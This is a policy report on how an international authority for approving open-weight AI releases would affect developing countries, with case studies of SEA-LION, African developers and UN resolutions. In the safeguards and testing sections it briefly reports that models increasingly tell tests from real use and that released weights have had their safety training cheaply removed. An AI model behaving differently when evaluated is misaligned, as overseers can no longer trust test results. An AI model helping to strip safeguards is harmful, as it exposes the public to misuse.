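# Developing countries and international limits on open-weight AI models

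## What open-weight models are and what an international release authority would do

An open-weight AI model is one anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Many governments outside the United States and China build local-language systems and public services on such models. Researchers and some heads of government want international control over the most capable AI. One option is a release authority, a body that would decide whether a developer may publish a given model. No such body exists. If states created one, many developing countries would depend on its decisions, though most would have built none of the models it judged.

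A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), stresses how much computing and money it takes to produce them. A free copy is therefore worth a lot to a country that could not pay for the training.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most of the advanced models people call open source come without their training data or the software used to train them. This may not matter to a hospital that only wants to run the model, but it will matter to a regulator who wants to know what the model learned from.

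The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers get API access, which means their software sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, on terms the provider sets and can change. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a team might fine-tune a general model (a base model) on Swahili court judgments. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models too, but the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's machines.

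Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for a state's ability to run, adapt and govern the AI it relies on without permission from another state or a company. Downloaded weights give a state much of this ability, but it still needs chips, electricity and engineers.

### Why publication is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards, because copies will already be on machines it doesn't know about. Özcan and colleagues say that open release has "no undo button". If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix the flaw for every customer at once. Licence terms do little to control how a released model is used. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

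Safeguards are also hard to maintain once a model's weights are released. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and providers of closed models add filters and watch for abuse. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and cheaply train away the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to frontier AI, reviews experiments on removing safeguards. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Another team removed protections from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold, but a provider that discovers this kind of misuse can stop offering the service.

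Fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and standard tests often miss the change. A university group that adapts a model to its own language could publish a less safe model without knowing it.

Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, which for now limits that kind of misuse mostly to well-resourced actors, although one of them could share an altered copy with everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can trivially disable some weak safeguards, but still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

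*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that managing misuse is "a shared international interest" because the risks cross borders irreversibly once weights are released. This argument is stronger for misuse than for some other AI risks. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does.

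### Which countries count as developing

The UN has no formal definition of a developing country. The most practical marker is membership of the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of more than 130 states through which developing countries negotiate at the UN. Membership follows politics and history more than income, so the group includes rich states such as Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates but not Kazakhstan, Moldova or Türkiye, which are poorer. "Developing countries" here means the G77's members apart from China. Because this count includes rich states, it will overstate any initiative's reach among poor countries.

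China's position is awkward. It calls itself a developing country and works with the G77 without regarding itself as a full member, which is why the bloc's joint statements are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". But China is also, with the United States, one of the two main supplier states, whose companies make the models other countries depend on. A release authority would rule on Chinese companies' models, while most of the G77 would be waiting to receive them. China and the G77 may both want weights to be freely available today, but for different reasons, and their positions would diverge very quickly if the Chinese government decided to keep its best models at home. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasted the United States, which sees no need for global controls, with China, which does not oppose them within the UN.

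### How a release authority would work

Nobody has written a statute for a release authority, so how it would work has to be inferred from partial proposals and from the tasks it would perform.

An international release authority would start with a release threshold. A developer that planned to publish weights would check whether its model exceeded a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) or a set level of measured capability. If it did, the developer would have to submit the model and wait for a decision; otherwise it could publish freely. Tse and colleagues want governance to concentrate on the few open-weight models at or near the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening other developers. They also report that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open weights. They would set the triggers for closer scrutiny lower than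 for closed models, because a closed model's provider can still add filters and ban accounts after release, while a publisher of weights can do almost nothing. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

Next, the developer, a government institute such as the UK's, private evaluators or the authority's own staff could test the model. Özcan and colleagues propose that safety institutes, outside specialists and international oversight bodies assess systems and define thresholds, while governments handle enforcement. The testers would have to examine the model with its safeguards removed, because that version will eventually circulate.

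Pre-release tests are not fully reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The provider can correct such a mistake later if the model is closed, but not if the weights have been published.

The decision would then fall to a council of states, an expert board, or an official who answers to one of them. The burden of proof may matter as much as who votes. Özcan and colleagues would release a model's weights only on credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that the US telecommunications agency NTIA took a different approach in 2024. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and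 to act later. A model whose dangers remain unclear after testing would stay closed under Özcan and colleagues' rule but be released under NTIA's approach. Because the tests are so uncertain, the burden of proof could decide many cases.

The authority would have four possible decisions:

- Publish: the weights go out, for good.
- Delay: the developer waits, for instance until software makers have fixed the security holes that the model is able to find.
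- Staged access: the public uses the model through an API while vetted researchers or institutions receive the weights, and general publication may follow.
- Refuse: the weights stay with the developer, which may or may not offer the model as a service.

The authority could revisit every one of these except the decision to publish, which gives a cautious official a reason to choose delay or staging when in doubt. Staged access could be a fair compromise for a country that relies on models built elsewhere, but it could amount to a refusal if the country's own universities and ministries are not on the list of vetted institutions. A waiting period would also put open-weight models further behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that Özcan and colleagues cite, estimated in 2024 that the lag was about 5 to 22 months, though it may have changed since.

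If a company published a model's weights without approval, the authority could not get them back. It could ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, to take the files down. Member states could fine the company, bar it from their markets, or press its home government to act. These measures might deter later unapproved releases, but they would do little about the copies already made, some of which would be running in ministries and clinics that had downloaded them in good faith.

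### The nearest official proposals

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short appeal published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of the day. The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

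An institution of this kind could call a meeting about a model, but nothing in the text would let it block the model's release. Although the signatories do not mention open weights, mandatory testing before deployment would presumably apply to them, since publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it.

The leaders wrote that oversight must grow "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also want countries in all regions to have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". These would help countries judge models, but the text contains no promise of access to the models themselves.

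Reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland and the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. The Finnish press release, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries plus the Commission. Either another country had joined overnight, as the open list allowed, or someone subtracted the Commission from the 22 names and counted Finland twice.

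Five of the 20 signatories belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Kenya and South Africa are not wealthy. Stanciuc noted that neither of the main supplier states had signed, nor had India. The origins of the appeal may explain some of this. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a club of Western leaders recruiting one another by text message. One of them, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

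The Paris call of 9 November 2026 came out of a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page carries a notice that the statement was still open to endorsement, so the difference is one of timing. Two of the nine, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, are G77 members, and only Sierra Leone is poor. The Canadian version also omits "verification" from its list of urgent priorities, though the word appears in the Dutch version and in the French presidency's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

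Unlike the September appeal, the Paris text mentions open weights, in a single clause among the developers' undertakings. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove or bypass safeguards, including by "abliteration", a way of editing refusals out of a model. They agree that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety work. The clause does not list public services, local languages or independence from foreign suppliers among those benefits. Mistral AI, which publishes open weights, and Hugging Face signed the text, but no Chinese developer did.

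The Paris signatories would not create an international authority either. They promise to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. The US government has chosen self-regulation. At the White House on 29 September, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions under that commitment.

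### Academic designs

Scholars have gone further than governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out the most developed scheme for a certifying body. It proposes an International AI Organization modelled in part on the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. The organization would certify states and leave them to license companies and models. A state would earn its certificate by regulating its own developers to the international standard. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips. These trade restrictions would help enforce the rules without an international body having to rule on individual models. They would also affect many countries that don't train frontier models. If a manufacturer in a developing country ran its factory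 on open-weight models from an uncertified state, members could refuse its exports.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a treaty based on a bargain rather than sanctions. The treaty would address catastrophic risks as well as wide access to safe AI and a fair distribution of the income from it. A release authority set up under such a treaty would have to answer for the models it withheld from poorer members as well as those it allowed to be released.

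## How developing countries use open-weight models

A local team that adapts a foreign model could lose more to a release authority if more of its finished system came from the downloaded model. SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a good example because its developers publish detailed methods and scores.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, has released SEA-LION models since 2023. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister put the budget of the programme behind SEA-LION and a sister model at S$70 million, and conceded that SEA-LION does not compete with frontier models (Tan, 2025). SEA-LION is relevant to countries poorer than Singapore because organisations in Indonesia and Thailand have adopted it.

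### How AI Singapore built SEA-LION

AI Singapore changes its base model often and does not seem tied to any one company or country. Version 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, *SEA-LION*, 2025). TechNode reported in November 2025 that the programme had moved from Meta's models to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. But version 4 also came in a Gemma edition (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, *OpenSeal*, 2026), and the release of September 2026 starts from Nemotron 3, made by the American chip company NVIDIA.

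AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the team adapted two Nemotron models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). For the larger one the work had three steps:

1. Continued pre-training. The model went on learning to predict text, now from 33.5 billion tokens (word fragments) with a heavy share of Southeast Asian material. Much of this was questions with answers, worked reasoning and sentences paired with their English translations. The step took 32 NVIDIA chips a little under eight days.
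2. Distillation. The model answered requests in the region's languages while a much larger Nemotron model, with 550 billion parameters, scored each answer token by token against what it would have written itself. AI Singapore then adjusted the smaller model towards those preferences. This took a day.
3. Merging. The team blended the new weights with those of NVIDIA's original. Ng and colleagues had used the same trick in version 3 to stop a model losing general skills while it learned regional ones.

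AI Singapore tested the result on SEA-HELM, a set of tasks that native speakers of seven languages helped write or translate. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing. One group of tasks, shown separately below, checks whether a model can tell safe requests and answers from unsafe ones.

| Language | Overall, before | Overall, after | Safety, before | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
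| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

In Indonesian, AI Singapore's training added only about two points to the base model's score. In Tamil, the base model was weak, and the training supplied most of the ability. Burmese also improved a great deal, but from almost nothing to a score that is still poor. The average across the seven languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4. The smaller model gained less, rising from 46.9 to 51.6.

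AI Singapore maintains the test as well as the model, and it compared SEA-LION only with NVIDIA's own models. The scores therefore show what the extra training added, but not whether another model would have served the region better. The safety scores fell in Indonesian and Filipino, the languages of the region's two most populous countries. This may be a mild case of the accidental damage that fine-tuning can do, though the test measures whether a model recognizes unsafe text, not whether it refuses to produce it. AI Singapore's documentation for an earlier release from May 2026, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, states that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it.

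Khmer and Lao, the languages of Cambodia and Laos, two of the region's poorest countries, are in the training data but not in the test. NVIDIA's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, also splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier tokenizer did. As a result, the model can take in less text in these languages at once and may learn less from the same documents. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant altering parts of the base model. Cambodia and Laos may therefore have benefited least from the newest version.

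A small organisation can obtain the hardware to run these models. The May 2026 version needs about 51 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single data-centre chip can provide. An earlier version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion powering AI tools for migrant workers, local businesses* calls this critical in a region where many small firms have no access to clusters of chips.

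### Who uses SEA-LION outside Singapore

Indonesia has the clearest example of everyday use. GoTo, which runs the ride-hailing service Gojek and the payments app GoPay, built a family of models called Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, GoTo put Sahabat-AI into a voice assistant that lets customers use both services by speaking local languages. IT Brief Asia describes a later chat service inside the GoPay app, which works in Bahasa Indonesia, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak.

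In October 2026, GoTo released a newer model with 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 3. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reports that the company trained it in eight days on about 65 billion tokens, roughly 10 billion of them in the four regional languages. In GoTo's own tests, the model beat open models of similar size and GoTo's previous model, which had 70 billion parameters. GoTo already uses it to help merchants join its food-delivery service, and Indonesian universities and public bodies can download it for free.

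A second service reaches more countries. The ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta runs a learning platform with partners in ten countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The platform's chatbot runs on SEA-LION, according to Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026). The platform's large numbers are targets, such as the goal of inspiring 5.5 million people given on its own site, AI Class ASEAN.

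Other well-known examples are further from daily use. UN Women's Talking Justice project would let migrant workers in Thailand file complaints about employers in their own languages. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* quotes a UN Women consultant calling it a proof of concept in late 2025. A few months later, GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reported that SEA-LION had enabled migrant workers in Thailand to resolve legal disputes. This much stronger claim came from an interview with AI Singapore's head of partnerships and was not supported by figures. An Indonesian server designed to bring AI lessons to schools without internet was a winning entry in AI Singapore's developer contest, but that doesn't mean schools have it.

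Most of these users are companies and charities. Governments pay for many of the models, but there is less evidence that ministries run services on them. Some official systems are closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found only three clearly closed models among 50 government-backed language-model projects, all from G77 members: Brazil's SoberanIA, an Omani model for internal government use and a Vietnamese administrative pilot. A ministry can use open weights without publishing what it makes from them, so outsiders may be undercounting government use.

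### What African developers want from a model

Sunflower, a Ugandan AI system, gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developer, the former Google researcher Ernest Mwebaze, tried American and Chinese models before choosing Qwen. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he chose it because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in the story, but allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, also reports that the developers tested models from Meta and Google and found Qwen better, though the comparison is based only on their own trials.

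Mwebaze also uses Gemma for newer work, according to Munga (2026) in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. Google's smaller models need less computing to run and fit on phones. They can learn speech as well as text, which helps where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that developers choose Chinese models for what they offer rather than because they are Chinese, and would switch if an American product suited them better. The Nigerian insurance-technology company Curacel already uses both Chinese and American models, and uses the Chinese ones for high-volume work such as data extraction.

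Cost comes up in nearly every account. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model to about a million legal files and told Xinhua that development and maintenance had cost roughly $25,000. Simons thinks a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million, and called the saving "the difference between having a business and not having a business". This is one founder's estimate, and the cost ratio could be very different for another workload.

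Some developers also value the control that open weights give them. Developers in several African countries told The New York Times that using downloaded weights was like owning a house, while paying for a closed American model was like renting one. *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026), a summary of the interviews by the Chinese state broadcaster 国际在线, reports that most of them want a model that runs reliably on modest hardware, lets them keep control of their data and adapts to local needs, rather than the newest one.

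Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan consultancy Qhala, estimates that training in an African language costs 3 to 30 times as much as training in English, because little text exists in digital form. 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a summary of a Foreign Policy article, also reports Gitau's view that Africans who build local-language models almost all choose Chinese bases. Mwebaze's switch to Gemma suggests that this may already be out of date. The same article reports that about 23% of people in South Africa have used generative AI, the highest share on the continent, compared with 9% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For now, then, a stop in releases would disrupt African countries' development of AI more than their people's use of it.

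### Whose models governments build on

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. By June 2026 it listed 184 projects, about 63 of them concerning models. Only 25 of those disclose which base model they use, and Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) adds that three-fifths of the foreign base models are American and that Chinese technology appears in six countries. Chavez, who co-wrote the index, gave a more detailed count from January 2026 data, when projects had named a total of 36 base models. Llama accounted for 14, the French company Mistral for 7, Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. About one in seven of the 36 was Chinese.

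China's share is much larger when measured by downloads. On Hugging Face, Qwen models had about 2 billion downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion, Fortune (2026) reports, and CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) explains that this higher total includes other platforms. Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site over a year. In September 2025, they were the base for 63% of new fine-tuned models there, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder reported.

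The two sets of numbers measure different things. The Hugging Face figures count downloads by anyone, including programmers in China and California, and one automated system can download the same model many times. The index counts government projects, some of which chose their base models before 2025. Chinese models were largely absent from the index in that period. More than half of the model projects in the index name no base model, in some cases because they have none.

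Neither source reports on developing countries separately, but the index gives some indication of their use. The five countries where it finds Qwen are Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the G77. Llama is also used in G77 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Chile, whose project is Latam-GPT, the best-known attempt at a shared Latin American model. G77 members would therefore be affected if either China or the United States stopped the publication of open-weight models.

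India has put more effort into training models from scratch, without using anyone else's weights. It has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. BharatGen, one of the projects training from scratch, publishes its weights. Two other Indian entries in the index, Sarvam and Param2, appeared at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. CNAS records these launches but gives no test results, so its record doesn't show whether the extra effort produces better Hindi or Tamil than an adapted Llama would.

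Of the 63 projects CNAS counts worldwide, 21 train models from scratch. That is a third, though CNAS's commentary puts the share at about 40%. CNAS finds that all of these models are far behind the frontier. Two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI. They can still be good enough for a narrow job. A Swiss canton fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's from-scratch model, and got better translations of confidential documents than from one of Meta's Llama models. Most developing countries couldn't easily build a model like Apertus. GoTo's chief data officer told The Straits Times that training from scratch is "often prohibitively expensive" (quoted in Malay Mail, 2025).

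### What would stop if new releases stopped

If every developer stopped publishing weights, the systems described above, including Simons's legal database and GoTo's assistant, would keep running on the files they already use. Their owners could also keep improving them. GoTo credits its latest gains to more training on Indonesian text, and it can collect more without anyone's permission. These countries therefore don't depend on new weights to keep their existing systems running, whereas a customer of a closed model does depend on its provider for that.

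The loss would be slower. In under two years AI Singapore published models on at least six bases from four companies, and new bases brought abilities that a regional team would struggle to add itself, such as reading images. Mwebaze's phone-sized speech models would have been much harder to make if Google had stopped publishing after Gemma 2. Meanwhile, users of closed models elsewhere would keep getting better ones. The harm would vary by task. A crop-advice service might stay useful for years, while a software company in Nairobi competing with foreign firms that use the newest closed models could be at a disadvantage within months.

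New base models are not always better for every language, as the Khmer and Lao tokens show. Speakers of those languages might lose little by missing a release like Nemotron 3.

Developers also use large open-weight models as teachers to help train smaller ones. AI Singapore trained its May 2026 version, which has 27 billion parameters, with the help of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. For version 3, Gemma and Qwen models generated about 5 million of the 7.3 million examples used in one training stage. If a release authority approved small models but blocked the largest, developers would still get new base models but no new teachers. They could keep using existing teachers, but the models trained with them would inherit the teachers' limits.

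Countries that start late would have the most to lose from international limits on open-weight models. Ten governments, all in lower- and middle-income economies, entered the CNAS index for the first time in the first half of 2026, including Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. They would have to start from ageing base models, while Singapore and India already have trained teams and collections of local text.

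All this could happen without any authority, because companies decide what to publish. Chavez reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release "in its current form", after an internal review found high-risk biological and chemical capabilities before safeguards were applied. Llama, which more government projects build on than any other model, may therefore have no successor of comparable standing. Meta has since released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which needs only one graphics card, according to The Business Times' *Meta releases scaled-down AI model that consumers can use at home* (2026). Chavez also saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards a more closed approach, though it was still publishing Qwen models months later.

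AI Singapore has protected itself by using several suppliers, but it has fewer to choose from each time one stops releasing open weights. CNAS finds that more governments are now training their own models, and accepting that these are weaker, because they fear foreign providers may cut them off.

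## What UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact say about openness and access

Since March 2024 the UN General Assembly has adopted at least four texts that mention open-source AI or open AI models: a resolution led by the United States, another led by China, the Global Digital Compact, and the resolution that set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. People who argue that developing countries would oppose a release authority are likely to quote these texts, because developing countries joined the consensus on them. But the passages on openness are short and hedged, and one of the texts also encourages testing before deployment.

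The four resolutions do not bind states, because General Assembly resolutions on policy are recommendations. SC Media described the first as non-binding. A government could join a release authority, or a company could stop publishing weights, without breaching any duty under them. The Assembly also adopted all four without a vote, so no state had to show which paragraphs mattered to it.

On open models, the UN General Assembly mostly "notes" and "encourages." "Encourages" is a weaker request to states than "calls upon," and "notes" involves no request at all.

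The resolutions also do not define "open-source AI" or "open models", and they do not mention weights. Under a strict definition, most models that governments download are not open source. The diplomats probably meant to include models like Llama and Qwen, but the texts do not make this clear.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March 2024. The United States led the resolution. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The 55 sponsors named on the draft already included Brazil, Kenya, Sierra Leone and South Africa.

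The resolution mentions open-source AI once, far down a list of steps states might take. The Assembly encouraged research and cooperation to "understand, balance and address the potential benefits and risks" of AI in closing digital divides, including the role that more open-source systems could play. It was asking for study, and no one committed to publishing anything.

Another paragraph in the same list is much closer to the work of a release authority. It encourages measures to evaluate and test AI systems, and to reduce their risks, "prior to the deployment and use". The measures should be "internationally interoperable", which roughly means that one country's tests should be usable in another. The paragraph gives nobody the power to stop a release. Elsewhere the Assembly used stronger language, calling on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with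 human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. That limits only the use of a system, so a government could accept it and still want the weights to be public.

The Assembly stressed that the standard of safe AI should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access" to its benefits. It also urged states to mobilise technology transfer to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms", a stock UN phrase meaning that the technology's owner has to consent.

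The UN General Assembly adopted the China-led resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador thanked the United States for its help, then criticized a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

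That quarrel may explain some of the wording. Both resolutions contain the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", but the Assembly only recognised a need for more collaboration to provide one in the American text, while in the Chinese text it called upon the international community to provide it. In the Chinese text the Assembly also expressed concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold back AI development, without naming any. China could cite this against American controls, although the United States presumably did not read it that way when it supported the resolution.

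The Chinese-led resolution is more favorable to open models than the American one, but still cautious. In one clause, the Assembly noted both the "positive benefits of open-source software, open models and open data" in spreading the benefits of AI and the potential risks. The words "among other methods and business models" also allow for closed services. The Assembly encouraged states to "consider the benefits and risks when scaling up" open-source AI. Chinese companies publish some of the world's most downloaded open models, so a Chinese-led resolution might have been expected to support them more strongly. Perhaps the cautious wording was needed to reach consensus.

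The resolution's preamble states that UN members "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI, while respecting intellectual property. This sentence may be more useful to opponents of a release authority than anything the resolution says about open models. The practical part of the resolution covers capacity building through training courses, joint laboratories, technical assistance and, again, technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. It has no equivalent of the American resolution's paragraph on testing before deployment.

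### How open models entered the Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy, on 22 September 2024 after negotiations led by Sweden and Zambia. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future and passed without a vote (Davies, 2024). However, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, more than ten states had "broken silence" on earlier versions, meaning they objected before a deadline after which the draft would have stood. Russia also proposed an amendment to the Pact as the summit opened.

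The first draft of the Compact, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, praised open-source software, data and standards "that can be freely used and adapted" as "digital public goods" but did not mention AI models in that passage. By its second revision, of 26 June 2024, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) had added "AI models" to the list. The first draft also included a commitment to develop, disseminate and maintain "safe and secure" open-source software by 2030, which the second revision extended to AI systems.

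The final text kept open AI models on the list of digital public goods but dropped the words about free use and adaptation. Instead, digital public goods must comply with privacy and other applicable law and "do no harm". Under this definition, a model that anyone can download doesn't count if it is dangerous. The negotiators seem to have gone back to standard UN language rather than reacted to frontier AI, since the UN Secretary-General's road map for digital cooperation had used nearly the same definition in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. An Assembly resolution on information technology for development has a similar formula, in which digital public goods "may include" open AI models that adhere to international and domestic laws, as quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development*.

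The June revision restricted the first draft's unqualified commitment to promote "technology transfer initiatives" by adding "on mutually agreed terms". It also added a principle on market power, which the final Compact kept. Under this principle, meaningful participation in the digital economy requires reducing "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but the Compact has no instructions for doing so. A release authority could worsen that concentration by leaving the strongest models with the few companies that made them.

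### What resolution 79/325 set up

In the Compact, states also decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. The Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year the Panel reviews existing research and issues a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore describe the risks of publishing model weights but cannot recommend a ban or the creation of an authority to approve releases.

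The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Neither the Dialogue nor the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can test or rule on models. Both must also stay out of military AI, a limit that would cause difficulty for any body that had to judge whether a model could help build weapons.

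The resolution lists seven themes for the Dialogue, and the last is "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models". The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June 2025, listed only six themes and mentioned capacity building only as "capacity gaps". The next revision, dated 24 June, added the theme on open models and a longer passage on access to AI applications and high-performance computing for developing countries. The timing suggests that the same governments may have wanted both changes, but the drafts don't show who asked for them.

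The UN resolution makes the development of open AI models a subject for discussion, with the aim of closing digital divides. A delegate could also raise limits on release in that discussion. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* therefore overstates the resolution when it lists "supporting" open models among its priorities.

Negotiators also weakened the follow-up. The draft of 24 June called for a separate resolution on AI governance, which had become a declaration by the fourth revision of 17 July. Under the adopted version, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact. These consultations are states' next opportunity to add language on release limits to a UN text.

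### What the Panel and the Dialogue reported in 2026

The UN's scientific panel on AI released its first findings on 1 July 2026, and its full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) reflects a broad consensus of the panel's members, not the position of the UN or any government.

It reports that in 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions everywhere else 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies made 91% of the notable models, so they make most decisions about safeguards and access. According to an automatic UN transcript, a speaker at a UN meeting argued that whoever has the computers also influences which risks get measured and which institutions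 count as competent to certify a model. A release authority that relied on existing testers would be subject to the same influence.

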